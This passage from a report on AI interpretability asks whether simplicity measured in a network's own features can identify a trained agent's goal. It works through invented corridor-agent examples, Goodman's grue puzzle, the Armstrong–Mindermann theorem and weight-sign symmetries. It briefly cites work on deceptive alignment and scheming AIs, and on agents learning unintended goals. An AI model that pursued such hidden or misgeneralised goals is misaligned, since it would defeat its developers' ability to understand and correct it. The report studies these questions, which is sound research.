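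The finding refutes the charge that "networks favour simple functions" is true by definition, but it helps less with goals. Suppose an independent measure ranks "reach the coin" as simpler, while the frequency among random networks ranks "reach the right end" as simpler. An interpreter who follows the frequency is using "simple" to mean "probable", and one who follows the independent measure has gone back to an outside language. This hardly matters for ambiguity of function, because the interpreter wants a forecast and can follow the frequency without calling anything simple. Frequency can't help with ambiguity of reading, and there the sceptic's argument leaves the interpreter with no reason to prefer one reading.

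### What counts as the network's own bias

Researchers trace inductive bias to many sources. Teney and colleagues list separate lines of work on architectures, optimisers, losses and regularisers (penalties that discourage certain solutions). Someone interpreting a network could add the starting weights, the training data, the stage of training, the list of features and the format of the input. *Mission* (2024) illustrates the effect of input format with GPT-2 language models trained on ordinary languages and on artificial ones that no human community could speak. The models learned the ordinary languages more efficiently, but how strongly they favoured those languages depended partly on how the text was cut into units and how each unit's position was marked.

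Differences of this kind can reverse the ranking of two goals, as an invented corridor agent with two parameters shows. The agent receives one number x, which is +k if the coin is to its right and −k if the coin is to its left. It computes wx + b, then steps right if the result is positive and left otherwise. In training the coin is always to its right, so every agent with wk + b > 0 behaves perfectly. To tell the two goals apart, we start the agent between the coin and the right-hand end. It goes left to the coin if −wk + b is negative and right to the end if it is positive.

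Suppose that w and b start as independent random draws from normal distributions centred on zero, with the spread of w being s times the spread of b. Among the agents that fit the training levels, the share that turn back to the coin is

arctan(s · k) / 90°.

| Coin signal | Spread of w relative to b | Turn back to the coin | Run on to the right end |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±3 | equal | 80% | 20% |
| ±1/3 | equal | 20% | 80% |
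| ±1/3 | 9 times as large | 80% | 20% |

The signals ±3 and ±1/3 carry the same information, yet changing from one to the other turns a 2-bit advantage for the coin into a 2-bit advantage for the right-hand end. Widening the spread of w restores the coin's advantage.

A defender of the proposal can reply that the table describes three different agents. Each has a definite signal and way of drawing its weights, and neither depends on an observer's taste. The scale of a signal affects what these agents do, even if it may seem too trivial to affect what an agent wants.

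This reply depends on the difference between contingent and arbitrary choices. A choice is contingent if it could have gone otherwise but is settled by how the agent was built. It is arbitrary if two interpreters who know everything about the agent could still choose differently, with neither having a reason for their choice. Nearly everything about an engineered system is contingent, so the sceptic needs to show that something in the measure is arbitrary, not just contingent.

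Suppose the agent in the last row starts with tiny weights, and gradient descent adjusts them until wk + b is close to 1 in the training levels. Each step changes w by k times as much as it changes b. With k = 1/3, training ends near w = 0.3 and b = 0.9. When the coin is on the left, the result is −0.1 + 0.9 = 0.8, so the agent runs on to the right-hand end. Random draws favour the coin by about 4 to 1, but training almost always produces an agent that heads for the right-hand end, so the two give opposite rankings for the same agent.

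An interpreter who wants to forecast an agent's behaviour has a good reason to use the optimiser, architecture, input format and data the agent was trained with, because training produced the agent. That reason doesn't extend to the feature dictionary, because the size and random seed of a sparse autoencoder don't affect what the agent does. Two interpreters can choose different sizes and seeds without disagreeing about any fact. The stage of training is an intermediate case, because the network did pass through every stage, but the interpreter decides which one to treat as the starting point.

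The programmer's code specifies a distribution over starting weights and level orders, but the actual agent began from one set of weights and saw its levels in one order. If we hold all of that fixed, and the hardware is deterministic, training has only one possible outcome. The goal it produces then has probability 1, which gives it a complexity of 0 bits, and every other goal is impossible. To get a useful measure, we have to average over starting weights and level orders that the agent never had. Averaging makes sense if we want to predict the next agent trained with the same code, but nothing about this agent determines how wide a range we should average over.

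### When the whole network comes for free

Any measure that describes a goal with the network's help can collapse in the same way. If the given information y in K(x | y) is the complete set of weights, a short program can run the network and print what it does in any situation. Behaviour that might take billions of bits to describe from scratch then takes very few.

A short program can also define goals that nobody would recognise as goals. For example, it could give a reward of 1 for whatever action the network would take in a situation and 0 for any other action. The program only has to run the network and compare. This reward fits every network's behaviour perfectly, including its mistakes, whereas "reach the coin" perfectly fits only an agent that never falls into a pit on the way. By this standard, the simplest exact account of any network's goal is a reward for taking the actions it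 would take anyway.

Carlsmith touches on the problem in a footnote. He says that people who imagine rewriting a network's algorithm as a short program usually assume the description is abstract enough not to "merely reproduce the network itself". He wonders how well arguments from simplicity would work without that assumption, and the example suggests they would work poorly.

A code built from learned features doesn't necessarily avoid this objection. A dictionary made from one of the network's last layers may contain a feature for "about to step right". In the invented dictionary of 65,536 features, the goal of keeping that feature active would take 16 bits, the same as the goal of reaching the coin. An interpreter could exclude the last layers, but would then have to decide where they begin.

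The interpreter must therefore treat only part of the network as given. Hubinger divides a model into a world model, an optimisation procedure and an objective, so the interpreter could treat the first two as given and measure only the complexity of the third. This requires knowing which parameters encode the objective, and an interpreter who knew that would have little use for the measure. A copy of the network saved before it acquired the goal is easier to obtain, since developers routinely store such copies.

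*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) discusses a related problem, the old argument that a waterfall can be said to play chess. A waterfall takes each starting state to some later state, and with suitable labels for those states, the changes match the moves of any chess program. But to use the waterfall to choose a move, someone would have to translate a chess position into a state of the water, and the later state back into a move. The essay argues that any procedure that did this efficiently could probably solve the chess problem without the waterfall.

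According to the essay, the same fault appears in a natural definition of the hardest problems in P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in time that grows only polynomially with input size. The definition calls a problem in P "hardest" if a polynomial-time program that can look up its answers could solve every other problem in P. Every problem in P then counts as hardest, because the program can ignore the answers and solve the other problem unaided. Theorists avoid this by allowing only a weaker program, such as one with very little memory.

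A similar rule would help here, requiring that whatever the interpreter starts with can't produce the behaviour on its own. This rules out the full weights but allows the bare architecture, or a pretrained network that doesn't yet head for the coin. A goal's measured simplicity can still be quite different for these two starting points. In Carlsmith's illustration, "wabi-sabi" takes far more bits to specify than "pleasure" for an interpreter who starts from the architecture, but only a few more for one who starts from a network that already has both concepts.

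Some questions give a reason to choose one baseline over another. If developers pretrained a model and then trained it to follow instructions, the pretrained model is the obvious baseline for asking which goal the later training gave it. An agent that learned to see coins and to chase them in one continuous run had no separate stages of training, so any baseline later than its random starting weights would be the interpreter's own choice.

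According to the essay, the format of the input can also hide some of the work that a goal requires. If whole numbers always came to us as lists of their prime factors, factoring them would be trivial. Similarly, if an agent receives the direction to the coin as an input, much of the work of pursuing coins has already been done. The format is a real fact about the agent, but the goal may seem simple more because of the engineer's work than the network's.

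### Concepts like "grue"

So far the sceptic has asked which part of the network supplies the language, but they could also object to the language itself, because a network might have learned concepts that don't match any of the distinctions people care about. The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed the original version of this puzzle in 1955. Every emerald examined so far is green, so we expect the next one to be green. But if we call something "grue" when it is green before 1 January 2030 and blue afterwards, the same evidence fits "all emeralds are grue" equally well.

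Goodman argued that whether "grue" is more complicated than "green" depends on the words we start with. Our definition of "grue" mentions a date, but someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" (blue before 2030 and green afterwards) would need a date to define "green". They would define it as "grue before 2030 and bleen afterwards", and would find our word the complicated one. Buckner (2020) explains in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* that Goodman concluded the only reason to prefer "green" is that it is entrenched in our practices, which may be a historical accident. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) stresses that the puzzle is why we treat some statements as legitimate conjectures and not others with the same support, rather than whether we can justify predictions at all.

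In an invented version for a network, an agent is trained only in corridors of up to 100 cells, with coins in random places. One of its features responds to the coin in those corridors but to the end wall in longer ones. We can call what it tracks a "coinwall". In the 65,536-feature code, "reach the coinwall" takes 16 bits. "Reach the coin" takes about 45 bits, because it needs the coinwall feature for short corridors, another feature for long ones and a third to tell them apart. The odd goal, reaching the coinwall, is therefore about 29 bits simpler in the network's own language.

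More training of the same kind wouldn't correct this. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* presents a theorem by Leslie Valiant about a learner that considers a finite number |H| of hypotheses. If

m = (1/ε) · ln(|H|/δ)

random examples are available, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis that fits them all will be right on at least a fraction 1 − ε of new cases from the same source. With 1,024 hypotheses, 116 examples are enough for 90% accuracy at 99% confidence. The formula depends on how many hypotheses there are and not on what they say, so a list of 1,024 goals about coinwalls does as well as a list of 1,024 goals about coins. It also covers only new cases from the same source. The training source contains no long corridors, so both goals get the same guarantee and it applies to neither where they differ. The essay calls this restriction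 the theorem's most serious drawback.

The essay then treats grue as a "small-n effect". A speaker who has only "grue" and "bleen" can define "green" once and reuse the definition, so the odd vocabulary adds only a constant, as in the invariance theorem. *Law without law* has a similar limit. It describes a yes-or-no test that agrees with an ordinary one until an observer's record reaches N digits and then gives the opposite answer. Its theorem guarantees that a pattern will probably persist once it has held for long enough, but that may take more than N digits, and the theorem gives no guidance before then. Neither result helps with a choice between two fixed goals.

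Real networks do use concepts that people can't recognise. An adversarial example is an input altered to fool a network, such as a photograph of a panda that looks unchanged to us but that the network labels a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Experiments by Ilyas and colleagues (2019), which Buckner discusses, suggest that the features behind such errors also help networks classify ordinary images, although researchers first attributed the errors to random noise in the training data. Networks trained only on adversarial images still classified new natural images well. When the experimenters removed the features responsible, networks became harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary images. Many adversarial examples also fool networks with other architectures and training sets, even producing the same wrong label. Different networks can therefore share concepts that no person has, so the evidence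 for convergence doesn't remove the objection.

The philosopher W. V. Quine answered Goodman that our ancestors survived by tracking some properties and not others, so we have some reason to trust the similarities that strike us. Gradient descent might play the same role for a network. But neither evolution nor gradient descent can select against a concept that has worked as well as its rival so far. Before 2030, a creature that tracked grue would have done just as well as one that tracked green, and in short corridors an agent that tracks coinwalls loses nothing. If something keeps networks from forming such concepts, it has to be a bias they had before training on any data.

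There is some evidence of such a bias in language models. The models in *Mission* had more difficulty with the impossible languages, though they also developed natural, modular solutions to unnatural grammatical patterns. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to critics in a debate about language models and linguistics, argues that the models' biases work more like soft preferences than fixed limits on what they can learn. One of these biases is information locality, roughly a preference for patterns among nearby words. According to the reply, the biases seem to match real properties of language, including some that linguists hadn't known about or emphasised. If so, the models' own terms fit their subject, at least in this domain. The 2025 paper on Goodman's riddle warns, however, that solving the puzzle for one concept isn't enough, and a bias that excludes one gerrymandered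 concept may admit another.

There is a more direct reply for ambiguity of function. Goodman's argument requires a perfect symmetry between the two vocabularies, so that any evidence for green is equally evidence for grue. Norton (2004), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, argues that this dependence on symmetry undoes what was new in the riddle. Whether or not he is right about emeralds, the symmetry fails for a trained network. Its weights already determine how it responds to a corridor of 200 cells, and an experimenter can build such a corridor and observe the response. If the feature responds to the wall there, "coinwall" is the right word for it, strange as it is, because an interpreter who used the more familiar "coin" would make the wrong forecast.

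This defence is weaker when the tests are hard to run. A switch at 100 cells is easy to find once someone thinks of it, but the agent might instead switch at 5,000 cells, or only when the coin is silver, or under any of endlessly many other conditions. The defence also doesn't help an interpreter who wants to know which reading of a fixed function is best. For that interpreter, simplicity in terms of coinwalls is no more obviously a virtue than simplicity in terms of grue.

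### Testing whether the remaining choices matter

Buckner faces a version of this problem when he asks which of a network's strange features are real. Some may be artefacts like lens flares, which carry information about a light source but get their shape from the camera. He recommends triangulation, a method from sociology, where no single kind of survey is fully trustworthy. Researchers ask the same question in as many ways as they can, and trust an answer more if they keep getting it. For goals, this would mean ranking them by every reasonable measure and checking whether the order stays the same.

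To test whether the ranking depends on arbitrary choices, the interpreter should keep the same agent and vary only the interpreter's own choices: the size, seed and type of the autoencoder, the earlier copy of the network used as a baseline, and the random matrices used to measure how hard a goal is to adopt. The agent's architecture and input format are contingent but not arbitrary. Changing them would produce a different agent, which may really have a different goal, so a change in the ranking would prove nothing.

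Suppose an interpreter ranks ten goals, which make 45 pairs, by five such measures. If the measures were unrelated, all five would order a given pair the same way with probability 1/16, so they would agree on about three pairs by chance. Agreement on 40 would be strong evidence that the choice of measure hardly matters for those pairs. The interpreter would have to report that the other five pairs have no settled order. The resulting partial ranking might show that "reach the coin" is simpler than "collect every coin except the silver ones" without ordering it relative to "reach the right end".

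Agreement between measures is weaker evidence if they share a flaw. For example, five autoencoders that all fail to separate coins from walls will agree about both. Buckner points out that until we know which design choices produce which features, we don't know what to vary to get independent confirmation.

"Reasonable" also has to exclude some measures, because for any two goals there is a code like Müller's that describes one of them in a single bit, and if such codes are allowed, no pair will ever pass. An interpreter could exclude codes with a particular goal built in, and baselines that already produce the behaviour. To avoid bias, the interpreter should fix these exclusions before seeing any rankings, and give reasons that would apply whichever goal a measure favoured.

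## Whether the network's language can separate a goal from the skill that serves it

Even if every measure ranks "reach the right end" as simple, the agent's goal is still ambiguous, because many planner–reward pairs would make the agent run right in every corridor. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that ordinary simplicity doesn't pick out the sensible pair, but they conceded that the proof fails in some languages. If the network's own language is one of these, and wasn't contrived to be, then simplicity measured in that language could pick out the sensible pair when Kolmogorov complexity can't.

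### Three degenerate pairs and a negated one

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the agent's whole policy π. A reward function R gives every action in every state a number between −1 and 1. A planner p takes a reward function and returns a policy, and the pair (p, R) is compatible with the agent if p(R) = π. Compatibility alone doesn't rule out any reward function, because a planner may ignore its input and return π for every R.

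This matters to anyone who wants to act on the agent's behalf. By a theorem of Everitt and colleagues, whatever the observer then does, the loss under some candidate reward function is at least half the worst possible loss. Results like this usually stop holding once simple hypotheses get more weight, but this one still holds because of three degenerate pairs.

| Pair | Reward | Planner |
|---|---|---|
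| (p_π, 0) | Zero for everything | Returns π whatever the reward |
| (p_g, R_π) | 1 for the action the agent takes anyway, 0 for any other | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | −1 for the action the agent takes anyway, 0 for any other | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

Here −p is the planner that treats any reward R as p would treat −R, so negating both the planner and the reward in a pair leaves the behaviour unchanged. Negating both in the sensible pair gives the agent that wants to avoid the right-hand end and always fails.

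These pairs are all simple because a short program can build them from any other compatible pair. The program runs the planner on the reward to get π, then either makes a planner that outputs π whatever reward it is given or defines a reward for doing whatever π does. Suppose the simplest compatible pair takes 10,000 bits and the longest conversion program takes 200. Each degenerate pair then takes at most 10,200 bits, and the negated version of any pair takes at most 200 bits more than the original.

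Armstrong and Mindermann show that penalizing computation doesn't exclude the zero-reward pair or the greedy pair. The zero-reward pair runs as fast as π itself. The greedy planner would ordinarily run π once for every available action to find the one that earns the reward, but it can be just as fast if it may read the reward function's source code, detect that the code merely wraps π, and run π once. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward also fails, because each degenerate pair has one trivial half. Requiring the two halves to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but it would admit hybrids that use the zero-reward pair in some states and the greedy pair in the rest.

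### F-complexity and the languages where the theorem fails

The proof needs a language in which the conversions are short. Armstrong and Mindermann collect four conversions in a set F: three turn a compatible pair into the degenerate pairs, and the fourth negates both of its halves. The F-complexity of a language L is the most that any of them can add to the length of any pair:

max [K_L(Fᵢ(p, R)) − K_L(p, R)], over all pairs (p, R) and all Fᵢ in F.

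L is *c-reasonable* if its F-complexity is at most c. In such a language, each degenerate pair is within c bits of the simplest compatible pair, and each pair is within c bits of its negation. The mathematics does not fix c. The paper calls a language reasonable, without qualification, when c is a number "that we feel is intuitively low enough".

In a language designed to make the sensible pair short and its rivals long, the conversions add so many bits that the F-complexity is huge and the theorem gives no useful bound. But whoever chose that language built the answer into it. Nobody chooses a network's architecture or features to make one reading of its behaviour short, so the network's language offers a fair test. The result depends on whether the four conversions take few bits in that language.

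### Whether the sensible pair could still be the simplest

The theorem shows that the degenerate pairs are near the minimum, but it doesn't establish where the sensible pair lies. Armstrong and Mindermann argue separately, and mostly informally, that for human beings it is well above the minimum. A sensible pair has to specify which of a person's choices are mistakes and how serious each one is. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair has to include the size of every such bias, while the degenerate pairs imply either no mistakes or the same mistake at every step. Judgements about what is rational also differ between cultures and individuals, so behaviour alone doesn't seem to determine them.

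Critics have replied that these arguments show that the sensible pair is complex, but not that it is more complex than the shortest program for the behaviour. If the shortest way to generate the behaviour is to run a sensible planner on a sensible reward, then every degenerate pair contains that planner and reward and is slightly longer, so a search through all pairs in order of length would find the sensible one first. The critics add that physics has degenerate pairs too, since one can split the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions in absurd ways, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics.

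The defence is that the sensible pair has to yield both the policy and the facts about bias, and two outputs normally take more bits than one. The exception would be if some simple rule derived the biases from the policy, but nobody has found one. Critics call this argument circular because it assumes that the shortest program for the behaviour doesn't already contain the biases. The theorem does leave open the possibility that the program contains them, and this is more plausible for some trained networks than for people in general. If gradient descent produced a planner with a goal, the weights contain both, but a network that learned a table of reflexes has no planner or goal.

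But the sensible pair can be the shortest and still be improbable. Suppose it has 1,000 rivals, each 5 bits longer. Under a prior of 2^(−length), each rival has 1/32 of its weight, but together they have about 31 times its weight, so the sensible pair has a probability of only about 3%. The negated pair may differ from the sensible one by only a couple of minus signs, and it could even be shorter in a language with "minimise" as its basic operation.

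The comparison with physics has another weakness. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity requires. This theory makes the same predictions as general relativity, so an engineer could use either. But two goals that predict the same behaviour can have very different consequences if someone builds an AI to fulfil them. A machine built to help the corridor agent would carry the agent to the right-hand end if it followed the sensible reading of the agent's goal, and away from that end if it followed the negated one.

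### Functions, parameters and the sign of a score

A prior over functions can't separate a goal from the skill that serves it, because all compatible pairs of goal and skill compute the same function. The following test of the network's language is original to this report and uses invented numbers.

A prior over parameters can distinguish between networks that compute the same function, because their weights can differ. Let x be +1 when the right-hand end lies to the agent's right and −1 when it lies to the left. The network computes a score s = wx, then an output v·s, and the agent steps right if the output is positive.

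| Network | w | v | Score when x = 1 | Output when x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Second | −2 | −3 | −2 | 6 |

Both networks output 6x. If we treat the score as how much the agent values going right, the first network scores the right-hand end high and pursues high scores, while the second scores it low and pursues low scores. The two networks implement a planner–reward pair and its negation.

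Suppose the starting weights come from independent normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The probability density then depends only on w² + v², which is 13 for both networks, so this prior can't favour one sign over the other. It can favour balanced weights over lopsided ones. Weights of (1, 6) also give an output of 6x, but w² + v² is then 37, which makes the density about 160,000 times lower.

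Training preserves the tie. The adjustment to w is proportional to v, and the adjustment to v is proportional to w, so reversing both signs reverses both adjustments. Every training run therefore has an equally probable mirror image that ends in the mirror-image network. The tie holds whether or not the path of training matters less than a Gaussian prior on the weights and the way that prior maps onto functions, a view Hubinger leans a little towards in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* The local learning coefficient is also the same for both networks, because reversing the signs maps the region of parameter space around one network onto the region around the other.

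Larger networks have the same symmetry if their neurons use tanh, since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). ReLU discards negative numbers, so reversing the signs around a single neuron changes the function. But a ReLU network can represent a signed score with two neurons, one for its positive part and one for its negative part, and swapping their roles negates the score. In all these cases negation adds no bits, so this part of the theorem still applies in the network's language.

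The other three conversions may add a lot of complexity. They are short in Python because one program can call another, but a network with a fixed number of layers can't call itself. To implement the greedy pair literally, the network would have to compute its own action in the early layers, give that action a score of 1, and choose the best-scoring action in the later layers. If the policy already needs all ten of the network's layers, none are left for scoring and choosing, and the F-complexity is infinite. The zero-reward pair would need the whole policy as a set of reflexes, which might take few parameters in a short corridor but far more than a planner and a goal would take in a game with millions of situations.

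A fixed architecture can therefore be an unreasonable language in the technical sense, for reasons unrelated to any particular goal. However, this applies only if a reading's length measures how much it takes to build a network that implements it. For an interpreter who only labels the parts of an existing network, the degenerate readings are short again. If 10 of a network's 1,000 components hold its goal, naming them takes log₂ C(1,000, 10), or about 78 bits. The label "it is all planner" names no components and takes almost no bits.

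To justify the 78 bits, the longer label has to predict something that the label "it is all planner" doesn't. If the ten components hold the goal, replacing them with the matching components of an agent that seeks the left-hand end should produce an agent that heads left as skilfully as before. A successful transplant would be good evidence for the boundary between goal and skill, but it wouldn't determine the goal's sign, because negating the reading of both agents would fit the result equally well.

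### Using learned features to break the tie

In the sign example, the score has no other use in the network. In a pretrained network, it might lie along a direction that the network already uses to distinguish good outcomes from bad ones. The right-hand end would then move the activity towards "good" in the first network and towards "bad" in the second, even though both agents approach it. That difference seems relevant to the agents' goals.

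Reuse also affects description length. Suppose the network uses the direction in 20 tasks. One bit can state a convention for all of them, such as "pursue high values". If the corridor is the only exception, naming it takes another log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, so the consistent reading is shorter. But reversing the direction and all 20 readouts together changes nothing, so the tie remains for the network as a whole. Breaking the tie requires an anchor, a use of the direction whose sign is not open to interpretation. This could be a link to words such as "success" and "injury" in a language model, or to the part of the network that estimates future reward in an agent trained only by reward.

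Several experiments could test whether such a direction exists. It should separate good outcomes from bad ones in material unrelated to corridors, before the agent trains on the corridor. Pushing the activity towards "good" whenever the agent faces a door should make it more likely to go through, and the same push should have a similar effect in other tasks. The most direct test would start from the pretrained network and train one copy to approach what it marks as good and another to approach what it marks as bad. If both copies needed the same number of trained parameters, the two goals would be equally simple in the network's language, but if the first needed 4 and the second 16, approaching good would be the simpler goal.

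Even given the 4-to-16 result, the direction might track what people call good rather than the network's own evaluation. An agent that reliably approaches what it marks as bad might have a perverse planner, or it might want things that people call bad. To prefer the first explanation, we have to assume that the direction expresses what the network wants, and description length alone can't justify that assumption.

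Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, gives another reason for caution. He argues that any variable we can easily extract from a person's policy will typically mix preferences, beliefs and biases, because otherwise extracting it would separate the three, which the theorem rules out. This argument does not strictly apply to feature dictionaries, which come from a network's internal activity rather than from its policy. But brains and networks may still mix the three internally. Armstrong notes that moral preferences for purity reuse part of the emotion of disgust, and that the anchoring bias is formally very close to a taste. Similarly, a single feature in the corridor agent could mean both "the coin is there" and "go there".

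### Whether the goal has a place of its own

Transplanting ten components makes sense only if the goal has a place in the network, sometimes called a goal slot. Hubinger also assumes this when he compares networks only by the complexity of their objectives.

Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* contrasts this clean kind of goal-directedness with a messy kind, in which the network may have no separate slot for a goal. He thinks mixed motives are fairly plausible, particularly in messy systems. For instance, a model trained to collect gold coins might want both reward and gold things. If a level contains gold cupcakes that earn nothing, the model will lose some reward by pursuing gold, and training will tend to weaken that motive. If coins are the only gold things in every level, training won't weaken it in this way. The two motives could then combine in many ways, and an interpreter looking for one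 short goal would misdescribe the model however good the language is.

Some animals may also pursue goals without representing them. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) discuss work by El-Gaby and colleagues, who found that mice encode their progress through the structure of a task. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the mice don't need an explicit representation of a goal to reach it. A corridor agent might likewise have a feature for "nearly finished" but none for the right-hand end. Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine a mouse that searches for cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. Its surroundings then determine part of its goal, so a list of its internal features would not fully specify that goal.

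A related objection accepts the theorem but denies that it is surprising. People are sometimes rational, often inconsistent, and occasionally act against their own interests on purpose. A planner and a reward can reproduce this behaviour only because they can reproduce any behaviour, and when a model fits that badly, we should expect there to be no best way to fit it. On this view, interpreters should learn the concept of wanting from examples. An apprentice mechanic learns what it means for an engine to "run rough" in this way, by hearing the phrase many times, noticing what the cases have in common, and accepting that some are borderline.

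*Learning human preferences* describes two scenarios, which differ in whether a few examples would be enough. In the optimistic one, some labelled cases of preferences and biases allow an algorithm to make sense of psychology papers, fiction and Wikipedia, and it learns the rest from them. In the pessimistic one, preferences and biases are so entangled that the algorithm makes large errors as soon as it moves beyond the labelled cases. Armstrong stresses that greater intelligence wouldn't fix this, because the categories themselves aren't well separated.

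Labelled examples of networks are harder to obtain than they look. The training reward can't serve as the label, because it would have been wrong for the CoinRun agent. If people supply the labels, the resulting concept of a goal may be better for the purpose, but it comes from them and not from the network's own language.

### Weighing goals against mechanisms

If a system might have no goal, the interpreter needs a way to decide whether describing it in terms of goals helps. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses Bayes' rule, much as Langosco and colleagues do, to compare describing a system as an agent with describing it as a device, and starts by giving the two equal probability. The paper's agents usually, but not always, choose one of the best actions for their goal. Like the zero-reward pair, a device accounts for behaviour without any goal, but here it is a serious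 alternative and may turn out to be more probable than an agent.

The test of the method used a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Devices respond to whatever is in front of them and to their own last move, while agents seek one of the balloons. The table gives −ln P in nats for each kind of description, so lower numbers are better.

| Behaviour | Device | Agent | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
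| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Hundreds of millions to 1 for a device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | About 900 to 1 for an agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | About 100,000 to 1 for an agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | About 12 to 1 for a device |

Another trajectory heads for one balloon and then turns towards a different one. If agents must keep the same goal throughout, the agent description scores 92.1 against 64.5 for the device, and the odds are about 10¹² to 1 for a device. If agents may occasionally change goals, the agent description scores 30.3, and the odds are about 7 × 10¹⁴ to 1 for an agent. The movements are the same in both cases, and only the observer's assumption about agents differs. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the probability subjective.

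The method doesn't rule out the negated pair either. It assumes that an agent fails to choose a best action with probability ε, and that every value of ε from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. Suppose an agent takes ten steps to the right in a corridor where the only moves are left and right. The formula gives these steps a probability of 1/11 whether the agent seeks the right-hand end or the left-hand end, because values of ε near 1 describe an agent that nearly always goes the wrong way. On a grid with four moves, only one of them best, a particular run of wrong moves is less probable than an equally long run of best moves by a factor of 3 per step, because the model spreads mistakes evenly over the three wrong moves and includes no planner that reliably chooses the worst one. Requiring ε to be below one half would break the tie in the corridor, but only by assuming that agents are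 right more often than wrong.

The comparison also depends on whether the computation used for planning is counted. Orseau and colleagues warn that if computing time counts against devices but planning does not count against agents, everything may look like an agent. They suggest compensating by, for example, doubling the counted length of goals. They also discuss AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, whose policy network plays well even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of that network is a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win" is short. But if the language's interpreter already contains those weights, the mechanical description is the shorter one. Taking the language from the finished network would therefore favour the device description, even for a system that seems to call for a goal.

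### What access to the internals adds

Armstrong and Mindermann end with a case in which an agent's internals seem to reveal its goal. Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls with a full house, which loses only if he has four tens. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have inferred from his confidence that he has the tens. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, and calling is rational under either, but her algorithm differs between them. If she wants the money, it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if that chance is above one half. If she wants to lose, it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half.

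But these two algorithms would also act differently when playing other hands, for example if Bob seemed nervous. A patient enough observer could tell them apart without seeing any code, so the ambiguity is more about which function is being computed than about how to interpret the algorithm. In a harder case, a single algorithm has two readings. Suppose Alice computes a number q from the cards and calls if q is below one half. We could read q as her estimate of the chance of losing, in which case she wants to win, or as her estimate of the chance of winning, in which case she wants to lose.

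The internals do help here, because an estimate can be checked against the world. If q is about 0.05 in hands that she wins 95% of the time, it's a good estimate of her chance of losing and a bad estimate of her chance of winning. An interpreter who assumes that a trained network's predictions are mostly accurate can therefore choose the first reading. Training gives some reason to assume this, since it often rewards accurate prediction. But the score s in the sign example doesn't predict anything, so no number of observed hands or corridors could show that it has the wrong sign.

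In a comment on Armstrong's post, the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes asked whether even a complete model of a human brain would help. He guessed that Armstrong would say no, unless one also had a function that took the model and returned the person's beliefs, preferences and biases. Poker shows that such a function could partly be built for beliefs, but to get preferences the interpreter still has to add an assumption, such as that the planner is more competent than not.

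Attempts to read goals from a network's internals have so far made more modest distinctions than the one between a goal and the skill that serves it. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, look inside policies but still rely on the intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for predicting a system by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. As Rajcic and Søgaard describe the method, a classifier learns to tell from a model's activity whether it was trained with sparse or dense feedback, and Xu and Rivera take sparsity as a sign of goal-directedness. The classifier might show that a network has some goal, but not which one, and its labels come from how people trained the models.

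Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Neither linear nor non-linear classifiers did better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that networks don't encode goals directly, because so many different sets of weights can implement the same goal.

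The sign example shows how this can happen in any network with a hidden layer. Suppose one task requires an output of 6x and the other −6x. Weights of (2, 3) and (−2, −3) solve the first, and (2, −3) and (−2, 3) solve the second. No straight line separates the two groups, so a linear classifier fails even though the tasks are exact opposites. A non-linear classifier could separate them by multiplying the two weights, but larger networks have many more equivalent versions. With 40 hidden tanh neurons, reordering them and reversing their signs gives about 10⁶⁰ settings for one function, and 1,000 examples are a tiny sample of those. The result is therefore good evidence that raw weights are a poor place to look for a goal. It is much weaker evidence that networks contain no goals, partly because sorting points into two groups is very different from pursuing a goal.

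A classifier might do better with quantities that stay the same across equivalent networks, such as the distances between a network's internal states for different inputs. These distances don't change when someone reorders the neurons or reverses their signs. But for the same reason, they are identical in the network with weights (2, 3) and the one with weights (−2, −3), so the classifier can't use them to tell whether the agent pursues high scores or low ones.

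## Whether network-relative simplicity predicts the goals training produces

Predicting where an agent will go next requires knowing which function training will produce, but not the sign of the agent's internal score. An experiment can test whether simplicity in the network's own terms predicts that function. If an interpreter measures the simplicity of both goals before seeing what the agent does, and correctly predicts that it will run to the right-hand end, the measure reflects something about how the network learns. Calling that goal simpler only after watching the agent run there would just relabel the outcome. Developers could use a measure that predicts correctly to spot a bad goal before they train a system that pursues it.

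### What would count as a forecast

The test needs a network that has not yet learned the task and two goals that earn the same reward in every training level. Before training starts, the experimenter measures how simple each goal is for this network and records which is simpler. After training, the experimenter tests the agent on levels where the two goals lead to different behavior, to see which one it learned. One correct prediction is weak evidence, because a coin toss would be right half the time, but coin tosses would be right for all of ten pairs only once in 1,024 attempts. In some pairs, the goal measured as simpler should differ from the one a person would guess, because otherwise intuition might predict the results just as well.

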